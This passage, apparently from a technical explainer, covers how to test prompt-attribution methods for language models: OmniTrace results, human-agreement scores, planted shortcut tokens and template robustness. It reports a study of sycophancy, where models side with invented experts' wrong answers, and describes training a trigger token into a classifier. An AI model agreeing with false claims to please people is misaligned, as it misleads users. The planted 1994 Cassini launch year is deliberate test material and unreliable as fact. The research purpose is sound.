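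Keeping only the selected evidence can reveal sources that a removal test misses. When Trinh and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B only the segment that ContextCite ranked highest, the model recovered 57% of the accuracy that the full context had added. Removing that segment from the full context lost only 7%, probably because other segments supplied the same information.

### Keeping the amount of text equal

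Some researchers use a "soft" test, which keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, scaled from 0 to 1, instead of removing a fixed number of units. It replaces the internal representations of the other tokens with zeros. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that this favors methods with higher average scores, because they keep more of the text. The table shows the paper's results for film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, where a higher test result is supposed to mean a better attribution.

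| Method | Words kept on average | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM, their own method | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Four gradient-based methods | 18–21 | 0.086–0.089 |
| Attention in the last layer | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing, which blanks internal representations | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second although they contain no information about the model. To correct for this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same fraction of the text on average. They then repeat the test for fractions from 5% to 95%.

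With this control, random scores had the lowest average of nine methods and Grad-ELLM ranked seventh on both Llama and Mistral. In the opposite test, which removes the high-scoring tokens, Grad-ELLM had the highest average on both models. But random scores still beat three methods on one model and two on the other, so equal retention doesn't make that test reliable.

Without the control, the soft test would penalize a correction that sets structural scores to zero. Dividing the Cassini scores of 14, 8 and 3 by 14 gives 1, 0.57 and 0.21, so the test would keep about 1.8 units on average. If the question and format line score zero and the passage scores 1, it would keep only one unit. Huang and Chan's adjustment can't fix this because zero raised to any positive power is zero. The control avoids the problem by keeping the structural units in place for every method.

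### How OmniTrace was tested

Yan and colleagues combine several of these controls in the October 2026 version of their OmniTrace study. OmniTrace ranks sources by the attention they receive while the model writes, so it needs no extra runs. They tested it on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B, with 300 questions about videos, 249 about audio clips and 400 about documents. Each document question came with 15 sources, about ten text passages and five images.

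One way to test a correction is to replace the sources it ranks highest with placeholders of the same length (black frames, silence, black images or blank tokens) and rescore the original response. The "lift" is the fall in score minus the average fall from hiding the same number of random sources, over three draws. The table gives lift in nats per response token for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, with the top fifth of each recording or the top two document sources hidden.

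| Method | Video | Audio | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniTrace | 0.016 | 0.077 | 0.351 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.016 | 0.100 | 0.368 |
| ContextCite | 0.016 | 0.099 | 0.389 |
| Similarity between the source and the response | 0.008 | 0.034 | 0.216 |

Leave-one-out and ContextCite took 16 to 41 extra runs per question. The 95% interval for OmniTrace's lift was entirely above zero for all three models and all three types of question, however much the researchers hid. Keeping only the selected sources gave the same overall result, except in some video tests.

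Leave-one-out and ContextCite had an advantage because they used the same placeholders and output score as the test. Yan and colleagues therefore treat these two methods' results as a practical upper bound. Other methods can still exceed it, because leave-one-out hides one source at a time while the test hides several. For example, with half of each video hidden, OmniTrace had a lift of 0.027 and leave-one-out had 0.020.

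For text, the choice of placeholder made a large difference. Replacing one random passage with blank tokens lowered the response's log-probability by 0.03 nats per token, but replacing all the passage's tokens with the same average embedding lowered it by 1.70. Yan and colleagues point out that a test using the average embedding would mostly measure the damage from the replacement itself.

The random sources matched the selected ones in number but not in size, and an image has far more tokens than a passage. OmniTrace tends to rank larger sources higher, with a correlation of 0.51 between score and size on documents. However, the correlation between size and the leave-one-out effect was only 0.09, so size probably explains little of the lift.

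Yan and colleagues also measured sentence specificity. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, OmniTrace scored 0.007 for video, 0.084 for audio and 0.245 for documents, compared with 0.022, 0.105 and 0.286 for leave-one-out. The sources OmniTrace chose mattered more to the sentence they were chosen for than to the others, but leave-one-out was better at finding such sources, especially for video, where its score was about three times as high.

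OmniTrace did much worse on documents with MiniCPM-o 4.5, where its lift was 0.105, compared with 0.451 for leave-one-out and 0.248 for simple similarity. Its default layers, the last third of the network, were chosen using Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Using actual removals to learn the weight for each part of the attention mechanism raised the lift to 0.432, with most of the weight outside those layers. A correction that works on one model may therefore need adjusting for another.

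Because the question and template were never candidates, the study tests how well each method ranks evidence, but it doesn't test structural dominance directly.

### Agreement with people

On the same documents, OmniTrace identified the sources that people had marked as evidence better than leave-one-out did. Its AUROC was 0.829, compared with 0.721 for leave-one-out and 0.743 for ContextCite. Simple similarity also scored higher than leave-one-out, at 0.763, although its lift was 59% of leave-one-out's.

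These results are compatible because lift measures how much the model's response depended on a source, while agreement with people measures whether the source contains what a person would need to answer the question. If two passages state the same fact, a person may mark both, but removing either one alone may not change the response. The model can also depend on a passage that no person would consider relevant.

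Cheng and colleagues trained their method only to predict leave-one-out scores, but on 20 of 24 models it ranked human-marked evidence first more often than leave-one-out did. A better match with people's choices therefore doesn't show that a method measures removal effects more accurately.

People can also overestimate the importance of the question. Ju and colleagues trained a model on multiple-choice reading questions, then tested it with the question left blank. It gave the same answer as it did with the question 64% of the time, while random guessing among four options would match about 25% of the time. For many of those answers, a low score for the question would be correct, even though a person would consider the question essential. The model was small and older than the current generation, and it still had the answer options.

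### Planting the evidence

A researcher can avoid both problems by training a model to rely on a known token. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes how to do this for text classifiers. The researcher inserts a special token into some training examples and makes it determine the label, then checks that the trained model performs as well as an ordinary model on normal text and follows the token whenever it appears. If the model passes both checks, a good attribution method should rank the token first.

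With a prompt, one can plant a false value in a passage without any training, as Abbas and colleagues did in *Cited but Unused*.

A planted answer can also be used to check the test itself. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) notes that a result near zero is ambiguous, because either the method is bad or the test can't detect a good one. To find out which, the paper deletes the only positive or negative word in a sentence, so the direction of the change is known in advance. If there were a second such word, it could hide the effect. The paper studies features inside a model, but the same check works for prompts.

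### Changing the structural text

If the evidence and answer stay the same, small changes to the template should not affect the ranking of the evidence much. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) uses four templates as a robustness check. One introduces the passage with "Context:", another calls it a document and a third calls it reference information.

Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, varied the framing and order of the prompt. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a claim even when it is wrong. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question, the biography of one or two invented experts and their wrong answer. The researchers used six layouts, two of which began with one of 15 neutral introductions, chosen at random. They tested five models of about 8 billion parameters, which gave 30 combinations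 of model and layout with 855 prompts each.

They used Integrated Gradients to divide the positive credit between the experts' text and the question. In 29 of the 30 combinations, the experts' text received a larger average share when the model followed the wrong answer than when it chose the correct one, and the difference was statistically significant in 24. The result therefore doesn't depend on one opening or one order, although it was weaker in the two Llama 3.1 models.

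Position affected both the scores and the answers. Depending on the model, the first token of the prompt had the highest score in 0.1% to 37.4% of responses. Reordering the same text also changed how often the model followed the expert, by 2.6 to 9.9 percentage points. According to the main text, the expert's claim came before the question in one order and after it in the other. But in the appendix, the question comes first in both orders and only the claim and the biography swap places, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

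Nguyen and colleagues excluded the opening and other formatting from the shares, so their study controls for structural text but does not measure how much credit it gets.

Scores can change without a flaw in the method because, as Ju and colleagues point out, a model may process two similar prompts differently even when it gives the same answer. Stability also doesn't prove that a score is right. In Chlenski and colleagues' study, average attention weights agreed closely between open models (a median of 90% of the variation was shared) but explained only about 0.5% of the variation in removal effects.

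### A test for the Cassini prompt

The following test needs a model that provides log-probabilities. It uses a false year so that the source of the answer is known.

1. Change the year in the Cassini passage from 1997 to 1994, and add nine passages of similar length about other spacecraft. None of them should mention either year. The change is small to keep the date plausible. Continue only if the model answers 1994 with the altered passage and gives a different answer without it.
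2. Choose the settings before computing any scores. Make the ten passages eligible, keep the question and format line in place, hide passages behind blank tokens of equal length, and use the log-probability of "1994" as the output score.
3. Rank the passages with and without the correction. Leave the question and format line out of both rankings. The altered passage should come first.
4. Hide the top-ranked passage and subtract the average fall from hiding each of the other nine. Then keep only the top-ranked passage and compare the result with keeping each of the others.
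5. Repeat step 4 with deletion instead of blank tokens. If a different ranking wins, the result depends on how the test removes text.
6. Change "Answer:" to "Reply:", paraphrase the question, and move it before the passages, one change at a time. Set aside any version in which the answer is no longer 1994. In the others, the altered passage should stay first.
7. To test joint scoring, add a second copy of the altered passage. The two copies together should still get more credit than any other passage.
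8. Remove both copies and ask, "Cassini was launched in 1994, wasn't it?" If the model agrees, none of the remaining passages should have a large effect. A method that also scores the question should give a high score to the year in it.

One prompt is enough to reveal a broken test, but comparing two corrections requires many prompts with different facts. Both corrections should be tested on the same prompts so that their results can be compared prompt by prompt.
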